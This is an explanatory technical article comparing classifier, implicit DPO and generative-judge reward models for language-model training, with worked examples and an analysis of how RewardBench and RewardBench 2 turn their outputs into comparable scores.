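# Comparing classifier, generative and implicit DPO reward models on shared benchmarks

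## Three ways to score an answer

A reward model, usually an adapted language model, indicates which answer to a prompt people would prefer. Developers need one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, although most people can look at two answers and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with ChatGPT, turns such choices into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Then they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. After training, a developer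 can also generate N answers to a prompt and keep the one the reward model scores highest, a procedure called best-of-N.

The data for all this are preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which a human labeller (or sometimes another language model) has chosen over the other. Some projects ask labellers how much better one answer is, and others have them rank four or more answers at once. Developers then convert these judgments into sets of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*).

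The rest of this section uses one made-up pair of answers as an example. The prompt is "Why does the Moon have phases?" Answer A says that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and that people on Earth see more or less of the lit half as the Moon travels around them. Answer B says, in equally good prose, that the Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon. Answer B describes an eclipse, so a labeller who knows the subject picks A.

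If a reward model scored B higher, training with it would lead the policy to give the eclipse explanation. Developers test and rank reward models to find such errors before paying for training that would pass them on to the policy.

### The classifier reward model

Lambert describes the classifier reward model as the most common kind. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a classifier, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that returns a single number. The model reads the prompt and one answer together, and the new layer computes the score from the model's internal representation of the last token.

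Suppose that A gets 2.1 and B gets 1.4. The numbers have no unit, and they acquire a meaning only through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength of an answer is the exponential of its score r, then

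P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between the scores is 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67. The classifier's estimate is therefore that a labeller would prefer A with a probability of about two thirds. Scores of 102.1 and 101.4 would give the same result, since only the difference counts. It follows that a score of 2.1 from one classifier and a score of 2.1 from another have nothing to do with each other.

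Training uses the same expression. For each preference pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss for the Moon pair is about 0.40. Had the classifier given 1.4 to A and 2.1 to B, the loss would have been about 1.10, and training would have pushed harder to raise A's score relative to B's. The labels record only which answer won, so the classifier learns scores that make the labellers' choices probable. Developers commonly train on the preference data just once, because a classifier easily overfits, meaning that it memorises the particular pairs.

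A single number is convenient for reinforcement learning and best-of-N, but it comes with no explanation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, lists this opacity among the design's main limitations, along with its failure to use the language model's ability to write.

### The implicit reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO starts with two copies of a language model. One stays fixed as the reference model. Training changes the other so that chosen answers become more probable relative to rejected ones.

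A language model can give a probability for any text, including text it did not write: it multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each one given the tokens before it. DPO uses this to define a reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the answer under the trained model, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the reference model, and β is a positive constant that controls how strongly training keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The implicit reward measures how much more probable training has made an answer. It is zero if the probability has not changed and negative if the answer has become less probable. Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula from the RLHF objective. Their full version has another term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are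 compared.

The probability of a whole answer is tiny, so logarithms are easier to work with. Suppose the reference model gives A a log-probability of −42 and B −36, and the trained model gives them −38 and −37. A has gained 4, which makes it about 55 times as probable as before, and B has lost 1. With β at 0.1, the rewards are 0.4 for A and −0.1 for B, so A ranks higher. The trained model's probabilities alone would rank B higher, because B is still more probable than A (−37 against −38).

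DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss above, with the implicit reward in place of the classifier's score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that developers can train both kinds of reward model from the same language model, on the same data and with the same loss, so that they differ only in how they compute the reward.

In practice, DPO differs in purpose, because people normally run it to get a model that writes better answers. Rafailov and colleagues tested it by evaluating the text their models wrote for sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. The reward is a by-product, available to anyone who still has the reference model. However, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes implicit reward models that researchers train specifically to obtain a reward signal, including a variant that learns from whole answers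 labelled correct or incorrect and then scores partial ones.

### The generative judge

A third approach is to ask a language model in plain words to judge answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides prompts for this that many later projects have copied or adapted. The prompt for comparing two answers begins with instructions to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The user's question and the two answers, labelled A and B, follow. The judge has to write a short explanation and then give its verdict as a letter in double square brackets, A or B for the better answer or C for a tie, so that a simple program can find it.

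In pairwise judging, the prompt contains both answers and the judge picks the better one. For the Moon question, a good judge would write a sentence or two about B's confusion of phases with eclipses and end with the letter A. In pointwise judging, the prompt contains only one answer and asks for a rating, from 1 to 10 in the version by Zheng and colleagues. A might get a 9 and, in a separate run, B a 3. Ten answers to the same prompt make 45 pairs but need only ten ratings. But a judge that rates answers one at a time can miss a small difference between two of them, and Zheng and colleagues expect ratings to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model is changed. The classifier and the implicit reward are also pointwise, since neither uses the competing answer to compute its score.

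The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, for 20 trials in total. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 trials. This fell to 6 when it was instructed to solve the problem itself first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it. The sample is small and the model is old, but all three conditions used the same model, so the differences come from the prompt.

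Some researchers score answers using the judge's token probabilities instead of its written verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses the log-probability of the token that names the winner as the reward. Razin and colleagues also examine a pointwise version, which prompts the judge to say whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes".

Judges also differ in their training. A prompted judge is a general assistant given judging instructions but no further training. A trained judge, such as one of the Prometheus 2 family of open models, has been trained further to rate or choose answers. *RightDiff* (2026) uses "LLM-as-a-judge" for off-the-shelf models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and "generative reward model" for trained ones, while Lambert uses the terms interchangeably. According to *RRC* (2026), developers typically optimise generative reward models to indicate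 which answer is better, whereas they design classifiers to predict a score for each answer by itself.

### What each kind needs at test time

| Kind of reward model | What has to run | What comes out | What its developers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One model, once per answer | A number per answer | A scorer |
| Implicit reward | The trained model and its reference model, each once per answer | A number per answer | A model that writes answers |
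| Prompted judge | One model, a judging prompt and, as a rule, generated text | A verdict or a rating | A general assistant |
| Trained judge | One model, a judging prompt and, as a rule, generated text | A verdict or a rating | A judge |

The two models behind an implicit reward need more memory if they run side by side, though Lambert and colleagues note that a tester can run one after the other. They also note that judges often need a separate prompt for each model, and more computation per item because they write out reasoning. Testing a judge requires only its text output, so testers can include closed commercial models. An implicit reward is harder to obtain because it requires token probabilities from two specific models, and some developers never say which reference model they used.

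### One leaderboard for all of them

Until 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out pairs from older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues argue that this had stopped working because labeller disagreement keeps accuracy on those sets from rising much above 60 to 70%, and because several newer datasets have no test set.

On 20 March 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released RewardBench, the first benchmark and public leaderboard for reward models. It consists of prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Many of the rejected answers have a verifiable fault, such as a bug in code. A reward model gets an item right if it ranks the chosen answer first. Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), the post that announced the benchmark, covers more than 30 models. At launch the software supported classifiers and DPO models, and the top five were two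 classifiers and three DPO models. The paper by Lambert and colleagues, in a version that includes models from as late as May 2024, lists generative judges in the same table. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, also ranks all three families together, across 24 model configurations.

The three families can reasonably share a table, because each chooses between two answers and the right choice is the same for all of them. A developer who needs a reward model also may not care how it works as long as it picks correctly.

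The table can mislead readers who treat it as a comparison of methods. Starling-RM-34B, a classifier built on the 34-billion-parameter Yi model and trained on rankings of several answers, topped the first leaderboard. Tülu 2 DPO 70B, a chat model based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, came second. The two differ in size, base model, training loss and purpose, so their positions don't show which of these differences put Starling ahead. Ai2 nevertheless made a claim about DPO models as a whole, listing among its key findings that they "fail to generalize to popular preference data test sets".

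Lambert and colleagues called the comparison of DPO models with classifiers "unstudied" because people use DPO models largely to generate text. They added that DPO training holds a model close to its reference while classifier training does not, and that DPO models usually go through their data more than once. Judges also need a prompt, which the tester has to supply. Whether it is fair to compare two families on the same preference pairs depends on how much of the gap between them comes from the way each produces its reward, and how much comes from other differences between the models or from choices the benchmark's makers had to make for them.

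## How a benchmark turns different outputs into one number

Answer A to the Moon question got 2.1 from the classifier and 0.4 as an implicit reward, and a good judge picked it by writing a single letter. RewardBench would count each result as one win, because all three methods put the chosen answer ahead of the rejected one. It then calculates the percentage of wins for each group of items and averages those percentages. The benchmark's makers chose how to do each step, and some of their choices suit one family of reward models better than another.

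### From scores and verdicts to wins

Ai2's published code has separate scripts for classifiers, DPO models and judges. The classifier script runs the model on the prompt with each answer, chosen and rejected, and compares the two scores. The DPO script does the same with implicit rewards, so the user also has to name the reference model. The comparison leaves out the constant β because multiplying both rewards by the same positive number cannot change which is higher. The judge script puts both answers into one prompt, in either order, and extracts the verdict from the judge's reply.

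Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a chosen answer that leads by 0.001 counts as much as one that leads by 10. Without this rule, the families would be hard to compare because their scores have no common unit. However, the rule makes accuracy unstable when a model gives both answers nearly the same score. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a newsletter post, examines a user's report that the benchmark's software gave varying results for a single classifier on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. When the gaps are that narrow, tiny numerical differences between runs are enough to reverse the ranking of the two answers.

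### Ties and missing verdicts

Lambert and colleagues count a win only when the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. A tie therefore counts as a miss, so a classifier that gave every answer the same score would get 0%, while random guessing would get about 50%. This matters little in practice, because scores with many decimal places are seldom equal.

Judges tie more easily than classifiers because some prompts let them declare a draw, and ratings from 1 to 10 leave few values to choose from. Stanford's AIMS lab hosts item-by-item results from Ai2's benchmark for 118 models. Each result is 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 means a judge tied. A judge thus gets half a point for a tie, while a classifier would get nothing. Ties make up less than 1% of rows, so the half points add less than 0.5 percentage points across the whole dataset, though they may add more for a judge that ties often.

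A judge can also write a reply that contains no recognisable verdict. Lambert and colleagues define a win by comparing two scores, which doesn't cover this case. A benchmark can count such a reply as a miss, give it half a point or leave the item out. If a judge gives a readable verdict on 95% of the items and gets 85% of those right, its accuracy is 80.8% under the first rule, 83.3% under the second and 85% under the third. Classifiers and implicit rewards always return a number, so they can't lose points in this way.

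Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) warn in *RewardBench 2*, Ai2's successor to the first benchmark, that the safety filters of commercial models used as judges may have intercepted some requests in its Safety domain. Such an error comes from the service around the judge and is weak evidence of how well the judge compares answers.

### One right answer among four

RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, so guessing scores 50%. RewardBench 2 uses four answers, one right and three wrong, in five of its six domains, where guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because it leaves more room between the scores of guessing and a strong model.

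The wrong answers differ by domain. In the Focus domain, they answer a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a rejected answer describes the bombings' effect on post-war international relations. In Precise Instruction Following, the prompt includes a condition that a program can check, such as an emoji at the end of every sentence, and only one of the four answers meets it. Malik and colleagues took all four answers to such a prompt from the same language model to keep differences in general quality from obscuring whether an answer met the condition.

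A classifier or an implicit reward gets an item with four answers right only if it scores the chosen answer above each of the three rejected ones. If a model ranks the chosen answer higher in 80% of these comparisons and its errors in the three comparisons are independent, it gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or 51%, of the items right.

Assuming that the three comparisons are independent is convenient but pessimistic. For a model that guesses, it gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, but the true figure is 25%. The comparisons share the chosen answer's score, so if that score happens to be high, all three tend to come out right together. A more realistic assumption is that each answer's score contains its own random error, drawn from the same bell curve. An accuracy of 80% on pairs then corresponds to about 61% on four answers. Without any assumption about the errors, the result could be anywhere from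 40% to 80%.

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and they attribute the drop to harder material. By this arithmetic, a model that scores 80% on pairs could lose that much from the change of format alone, even if the new wrong answers were no harder to spot.

Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with each judge, neither of which requires three comparisons. With the first, the judge sees all four answers together and picks the best. With the second, it rates each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the software then compares the four ratings as if they were rewards. They found that judges often give several answers the same rating. When the right answer ties for the top rating, the judge gets partial credit: half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie, and a quarter for a four-way tie. This equals the average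 score from breaking the tie at random, so a judge that rates every answer 10 scores exactly 25%.

Malik and colleagues report the better result from two prompts for each judge, because nobody has settled how best to prompt a judge and they wanted to give judges the best chance. A developer would probably also try more than one prompt and keep the better one. Still, choosing the higher of two results on the test items can only raise a judge's score, and a finished classifier doesn't get this advantage because it has no second prompt to try.

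### Several right answers

The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than green. The Ties score combines a test of that ranking with a test of whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

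Suppose a classifier gives red 3.0, green 2.8 and the wrong answer brown 1.0. Red and green differ by only 0.2 and both are far above brown, so the classifier passes both tests. If it gave green 1.2 instead, it would still pass the first test but fail the second, because the gap between red and green (1.8) would be much larger than the gap between green and brown (0.2). Training a policy on such scores would mostly teach it to answer "red".

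In the Ties domain, the size of a gap matters only relative to other gaps from the same model, so the models don't need a common unit. Coarse ratings can even help a judge here. One that gives red and green 10 and brown 1 passes both tests perfectly, but the same coarseness loses points on items with one right answer. A Ties prompt can have more than 20 answers to score, so Ai2's code always uses the rating prompt there. Elsewhere, it has judges compare four answers together by default.

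### How the averages work

The first RewardBench has 2,985 items in four main sections and about 17,200 more in a fifth section called Prior Sets. Lambert and colleagues combine the sections as follows.

| Section | Items | Material | How its subsets combine | Share of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Open-ended requests, mostly with a clear difference in quality | By number of items | 2/9 |
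| Chat Hard | 456 | Trick questions and subtly wrong answers | By number of items | 2/9 |
| Safety | 740 | Requests to refuse, and harmless ones that look dangerous | By number of items | 2/9 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Maths, and code in six programming languages | Maths and code count equally | 2/9 |
| Prior Sets | About 17,200 | Test sets from four older preference datasets | Each dataset counts equally | 1/9 |

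Ai2's documentation includes the subset results for one classifier, Beaver-7B-v1.0-cost, and they make a good worked example. On Safety, this model puts the refusal first for every one of 154 requests that a model should refuse. But it prefers the helpful answer for only 28% of 250 harmless requests that contain alarming words. Weighting by items, as the benchmark does, gives it 72.2% for the section. If the five subsets counted equally, it would get 81.6%, because the large subset on which it fails would weigh less. On Reasoning it gets 64% of the code items and 30% of the maths items right. Equal weights give 46.7%, and weighting by items would have given 53.1%, since there are more than twice as many code items. (These section scores are arithmetic from the subset results.)

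Any choice of weights reflects a view of what a reward model is for. UltraRM-13B, a classifier that favours helpful answers, gets 54.3 on Safety because it often scores compliant answers above the refusals that the benchmark counts as correct. Lambert and colleagues concede that such a score may unfairly penalise a reward model whose developers plan to pair it with a separate safety filter.

RewardBench 2 gives its six domains equal weight. The Ties domain has 102 prompts and the Focus domain has 495, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt.

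### What Prior Sets does to each family

The Prior Sets section collects test data from four older preference datasets: two from Anthropic, one from OpenAI on summarisation, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Lambert and colleagues give Prior Sets half the weight of the other sections because its labels are noisy and its tasks are poorly defined. Ai2's peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in 2025, keeps this weighting.

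Among the top 20 open models, the DPO models score between 48 and 56 on Prior Sets, which is close to chance, while the classifiers score between 71 and 75. Some generative judges have no Prior Sets score, so their final score is the unweighted average of the other four sections.

If F is a model's average over the four main sections and P is its Prior Sets score, then

final score = (8 × F + P) / 9

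A model therefore loses one ninth of the difference between its score on the main sections (F) and its score on Prior Sets (P). A DPO model that scores 80 on the main sections and 50 on Prior Sets loses 3.3 points, while a classifier that scores 80 and 74 loses 0.7. A judge without a Prior Sets score loses no points.

The next table applies this to eight of the models. The last column is arithmetic from the section scores that Lambert and colleagues published.

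| Model | Kind | Published score | Prior Sets | Average of the four main sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Classifier | 89.0 | 74.3 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge | 88.1 | None | 88.1 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | Judge | 84.3 | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Classifier | 81.4 | 71.4 | 82.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Judge | 80.7 | None | 80.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Classifier | 79.3 | 75.3 | 79.8 |
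| StableLM 2 12B Chat | DPO | 77.4 | 48.4 | 81.0 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | DPO | 76.1 | 52.8 | 79.0 |

In the published ranking, StableLM 2 12B Chat is 1.9 points behind RM-Mistral-7B. On the four main sections alone, it is 1.2 points ahead and also passes Claude 3 Opus, moving from 13th place to 10th. ArmoRM's lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro grows from 0.9 to 2.7 points. The published gap is smaller because Gemini has no score for Prior Sets, a section that lowers almost every model's average. If Gemini had scored between 71 and 74 on Prior Sets, as the three GPT-4 models did, its overall score would have been about 86.

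Some of the classifiers had an advantage on this section. Lambert and colleagues note that UltraRM-13B and PairRM trained on the training splits of the same datasets, which contain different items but the same kind of prompt and the same labelling habits. The Starling classifiers did not train on those splits, yet Starling-RM-34B still scores 71.4, and the GPT-4 models, which are general assistants given a judging prompt, do about as well. Familiarity with the datasets therefore can't explain the whole gap between classifiers and DPO models, and leaving the section out would hide a real weakness of the DPO models.

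Mixing the two kinds of average in one column is harder to defend. If a classifier has a Prior Sets score and a judge does not, their averages cover different tests, so it is better to compare them on the four sections that both completed.

### More computation for the same item

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much computation a model uses to reach its decision. Suppose all the models are the same size, and each compares two 400-token answers to a 100-token prompt. A classifier processes 1,000 tokens, and an implicit reward 2,000, because two models read everything. A judge with 200 tokens of instructions reads 1,100 and may write another 300. If it writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning instead, the total is 6,100, and eight such runs followed by a vote take 48,800, nearly 50 times the classifier's total. The judge also takes longer than these totals suggest, because a model can read many tokens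 in parallel but has to write them one at a time.

Malik and colleagues report that running all of RewardBench 2 on H100 chips takes around 8 minutes for an average 8-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter one.

Using more computation can make a judge more accurate. GPT-4, for example, accepted fewer wrong maths answers when Zheng and colleagues had it solve the problem first. Another way to use more computation is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Voting makes a judge more consistent, but it improves accuracy only on items where the judge already tends towards the right answer. If runs err independently, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time on an item the judge gets right 80% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time on an item it gets right 40% of the time. Repeated runs of one model also tend to share mistakes, which is a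 reason to combine different models.

Lambert and colleagues' full results include one panel of judges, labeled with the names GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Ai2's code requires an odd number of judges, and its example of such a panel also includes Llama 3 70B. The panel's published score is higher than Claude 3 Sonnet's (75.6 against 75.0) only because the panel has no Prior Sets score and Claude 3 Sonnet does. On the four main sections, the panel gets 75.6 and Claude 3 Sonnet gets 75.7, with the panel doing better on Chat and Reasoning and worse on Chat Hard and Safety. A single panel of early-2024 models is weak evidence about voting in general, and newer systems often sample many judgments from one trained judge instead.

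Token probabilities offer an improvement that takes less computation, at least for ratings. Suppose a judge's most likely rating is 5 out of 5 for both answers, so the written ratings tie. For the first answer, the judge gives probabilities of 60% to a 5, 30% to a 4 and 10% to a 3, an average of 4.5. For the second, it gives 40% to a 5, 30% to a 3 and 30% to a 2, an average of 3.5. Comparing the averages breaks the tie in favour of the first answer without generating more text. It also turns a scale of five values into a nearly continuous one, much like a classifier's. This works only if the judge's provider reveals the probabilities.

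Whether the extra compute should count against a judge depends on the job. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score every answer the policy generates, and a judge that needs eight long runs per comparison could use more compute than the rest of the training. Someone who only wants to pick the best of a few answers once may accept the extra compute.

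## What the implicit reward owes to its reference model

A classifier's score depends on one model, but an implicit reward depends on both the trained model and its reference model. Leaving out the reference model lowered the RewardBench averages of 14 DPO models by 4.5 to 18 points, even though the trained models were unchanged. The derivation of the implicit reward helps explain why.

### Deriving the reward from the policy

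Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of RLHF. The policy should write answers that earn a high reward r(x, y), but it should also stay close to the reference model. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from, and a policy that maximises reward alone can end up giving the same few answers. For a prompt x, training therefore looks for the policy π that maximises

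E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over the answers the policy generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the same answers, and it is zero when π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) for every answer y. β is the constant from the DPO formula.

Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they can go into one average:

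E[ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) ) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator if that expression were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values for all possible answers don't generally add up to 1. Their sum is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

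and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best policy is π* itself. It starts from the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards answers with a high reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

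r(x, y) = β × log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

DPO reverses the derivation above by starting with the policy and working back to a reward. Any trained model π is the best possible policy for the reward β × log(π / π_ref). (With this reward, Z(x) equals 1 and π* equals π.) The same holds for any other reference model that gives every answer some probability. Each reference model yields a different reward, so a trained model has no particular implicit reward until its reference model is specified.

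### Comparing answers to different prompts

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can calculate it exactly. DPO doesn't need it because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β × log Z(x) cancels when both answers belong to the same prompt. When they belong to different prompts, the difference between their β × log Z(x) terms remains.

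The effect appears in a toy case where each prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 0.1.

| Prompt | Answer | True reward | Probability under the best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better | 0.1 | 73% | 0.038 |
| 1 | Worse | 0 | 27% | −0.062 |
| 2 | Either | 0.3 | 50% | 0 |

For prompt 1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 apart, just like the true rewards. But the better answer to prompt 1 has a higher implicit reward (0.038) than either answer to prompt 2 (0), even though its true reward is much lower. The two answers to prompt 2 are equally good, so the best policy gives them the same probabilities as the reference model does.

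Because the implicit reward leaves out Z(x), which varies by prompt, its values can't be compared directly across prompts. A fixed cut-off, such as keeping every answer with an implicit reward above 0.5, would treat prompts differently for reasons unrelated to quality. A higher average on one set of prompts than on another also doesn't mean that the answers in the first set are better. Accuracy on preference pairs and best-of-N are safe, because they only compare answers to the same prompt. Reward gaps between two answers to the same prompt can also be compared across prompts, because Z(x) cancels within each gap. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses these gaps to select training data.

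The missing term also limits training. *GIFT* (2025), which proposes a related method, points out that DPO has to learn from pairs of answers and can't use a rating of a single answer. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the same prompt-dependent constant for image generators, so the problem isn't specific to text.

Training a classifier only on pairs doesn't ensure that its scores are comparable between prompts either, though they might still be roughly comparable. The classifier could add 5 to every score for one prompt without changing its loss. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and they show that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. DPO fixes the zero point by requiring the policy's probabilities to add up to 1, which has nothing to do with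 how good the answers are.

The constant β, which RewardBench leaves out, affects only the scale of the reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) set β to 0.03, so a log-probability gain of 6 gives a reward of 0.18, compared with 0.6 if β were 0.1.

### One policy with three different scores

Suppose a new prompt has a good answer A of 50 tokens and a poor answer B of 25 tokens, and β is again 0.1. The next table shows how the implicit reward ranks them with the correct reference model, with no reference model and with a wrong one.

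| | Answer A | Answer B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the trained model | −60 | −40 | |
| Log-probability under the correct reference model | −66 | −42 | |
| Log-probability under a wrong reference model | −61 | −44 | |
| Implicit reward with the correct reference model | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| Reference-free score | −60 | −40 | B |
| Implicit reward with the wrong reference model | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |

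As in the Moon example, training has favoured A, but B is still more probable. The correct implicit reward therefore ranks A higher, while the reference-free score ranks B higher.

The wrong reference model adds an error to each reward:

reward with wrong reference = correct reward + β × log( π_ref(y | x) / π_wrong(y | x) )

For A the error is 0.1 × (−66 + 61) = −0.5, and for B it is 0.1 × (−42 + 44) = 0.2. Unlike Z(x), this error depends on the answer, so it doesn't cancel. The wrong model's log-probabilities are within 8% of the correct ones, but the implicit reward is a small difference between two large numbers, so an error this small can still reverse the ranking.

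### The effect of length

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each of which is zero or negative because a probability is at most 1. Adding a token, even a useful one, can never raise the reference-free score. Lambert and colleagues note this length penalty when they suggest using the reference-free score if the reference model is unavailable or computing power is limited. In the example, the penalty hurts A, which has twice as many tokens as B.

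*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the implicit reward is also a sum over tokens. Each term, however, compares the token's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model. A token whose probability stayed the same adds nothing, so a longer answer does not automatically score lower.

Dividing the reference-free score by the number of tokens removes the automatic penalty for length. A then scores −1.2 per token and B scores −1.6, so A is ahead. But if B had the same total over 40 tokens, it would average −1.0 and rank above A. Averaging favours predictable text, including stock phrases that add little to an answer.

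Dividing a full implicit reward by length can create a bias. Suppose two answers both gain 5 at the word that names the right cause, and one of them also has 20 tokens whose probabilities training left unchanged. Their total rewards are equal, but the shorter answer has the higher average. If both rewards were negative, the longer answer would have the higher average, because the extra tokens would bring it closer to zero. The standard DPO loss also uses totals, so the average isn't the quantity that training adjusted.

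When the reference model is missing, *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of subtle errors and writing style, sets its probability to 1 for every answer. *Reward Auditor* does the same. This gives the reference-free score, but it isn't a neutral assumption, because a language model's probabilities have to add up to 1 across all answers. A model that picked each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would give every token a log-probability of about −11.5. With that model as the reference, each extra token would add 11.5 to the score before counting its own log-probability, and longer answers would usually win.

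*RMGAP* tests a reference-free score called EndoRM, which gives the first token's log-probability full weight and each later token 0.93 times the weight of the one before. This keeps long answers from accumulating an ever larger penalty, but it also puts about 89% of the weight on the first 30 tokens. The benchmark's answers average between 412 and 1,454 tokens, depending on the domain, so most of each answer hardly affects its score.

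EndoRM nevertheless gets 61.3% of pairs right with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general assistant, while a DPO model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, gets 55.4% with its reference model. The two scores come from different language models, so the gap is weak evidence of which scoring rule is better. The benchmark may also favor EndoRM. The benchmark's makers had a language model read the finished answers and write a prompt to fit each one, which probably makes the right answer easier to predict from its prompt.

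### RewardBench without the reference model

Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models with and without their reference models. The table below gives the results for eight of them. The averages don't match those on the paper's main leaderboard, even with Prior Sets left out, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Model | Average with reference | Average without | Change in Chat | Change in Chat Hard | Change in Safety | Change in Reasoning |
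|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 72.2 | 64.1 | +25.1 | −30.7 | −26.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 72.0 | 65.3 | +30.7 | −29.1 | −30.6 | +2.5 |
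| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 70.4 | 62.4 | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 |

Without the reference models, all 14 averages fall and the ranking changes. Qwen1.5 7B Chat moves from 11th to first. The gap between the highest and lowest average also shrinks, from 12.5 points to 7.2, which makes the models harder to tell apart.

Safety scores fall for every model when the reference model is removed, by between 9.8 and 48.7 points. Because scores cannot exceed 100, Nous Hermes can have scored at most 51.3 without its reference model, which is about what guessing would give. A plausible reason for the drop is that many of the chosen answers in this section are refusals. Training can make a refusal much more probable than it was and still leave it less probable than a compliant answer. The implicit reward would then rank the refusal above the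 compliant answer, while the reference-free score would rank it below. The length penalty is an unlikely cause because Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that chosen answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, so a preference for short answers should do little harm overall.

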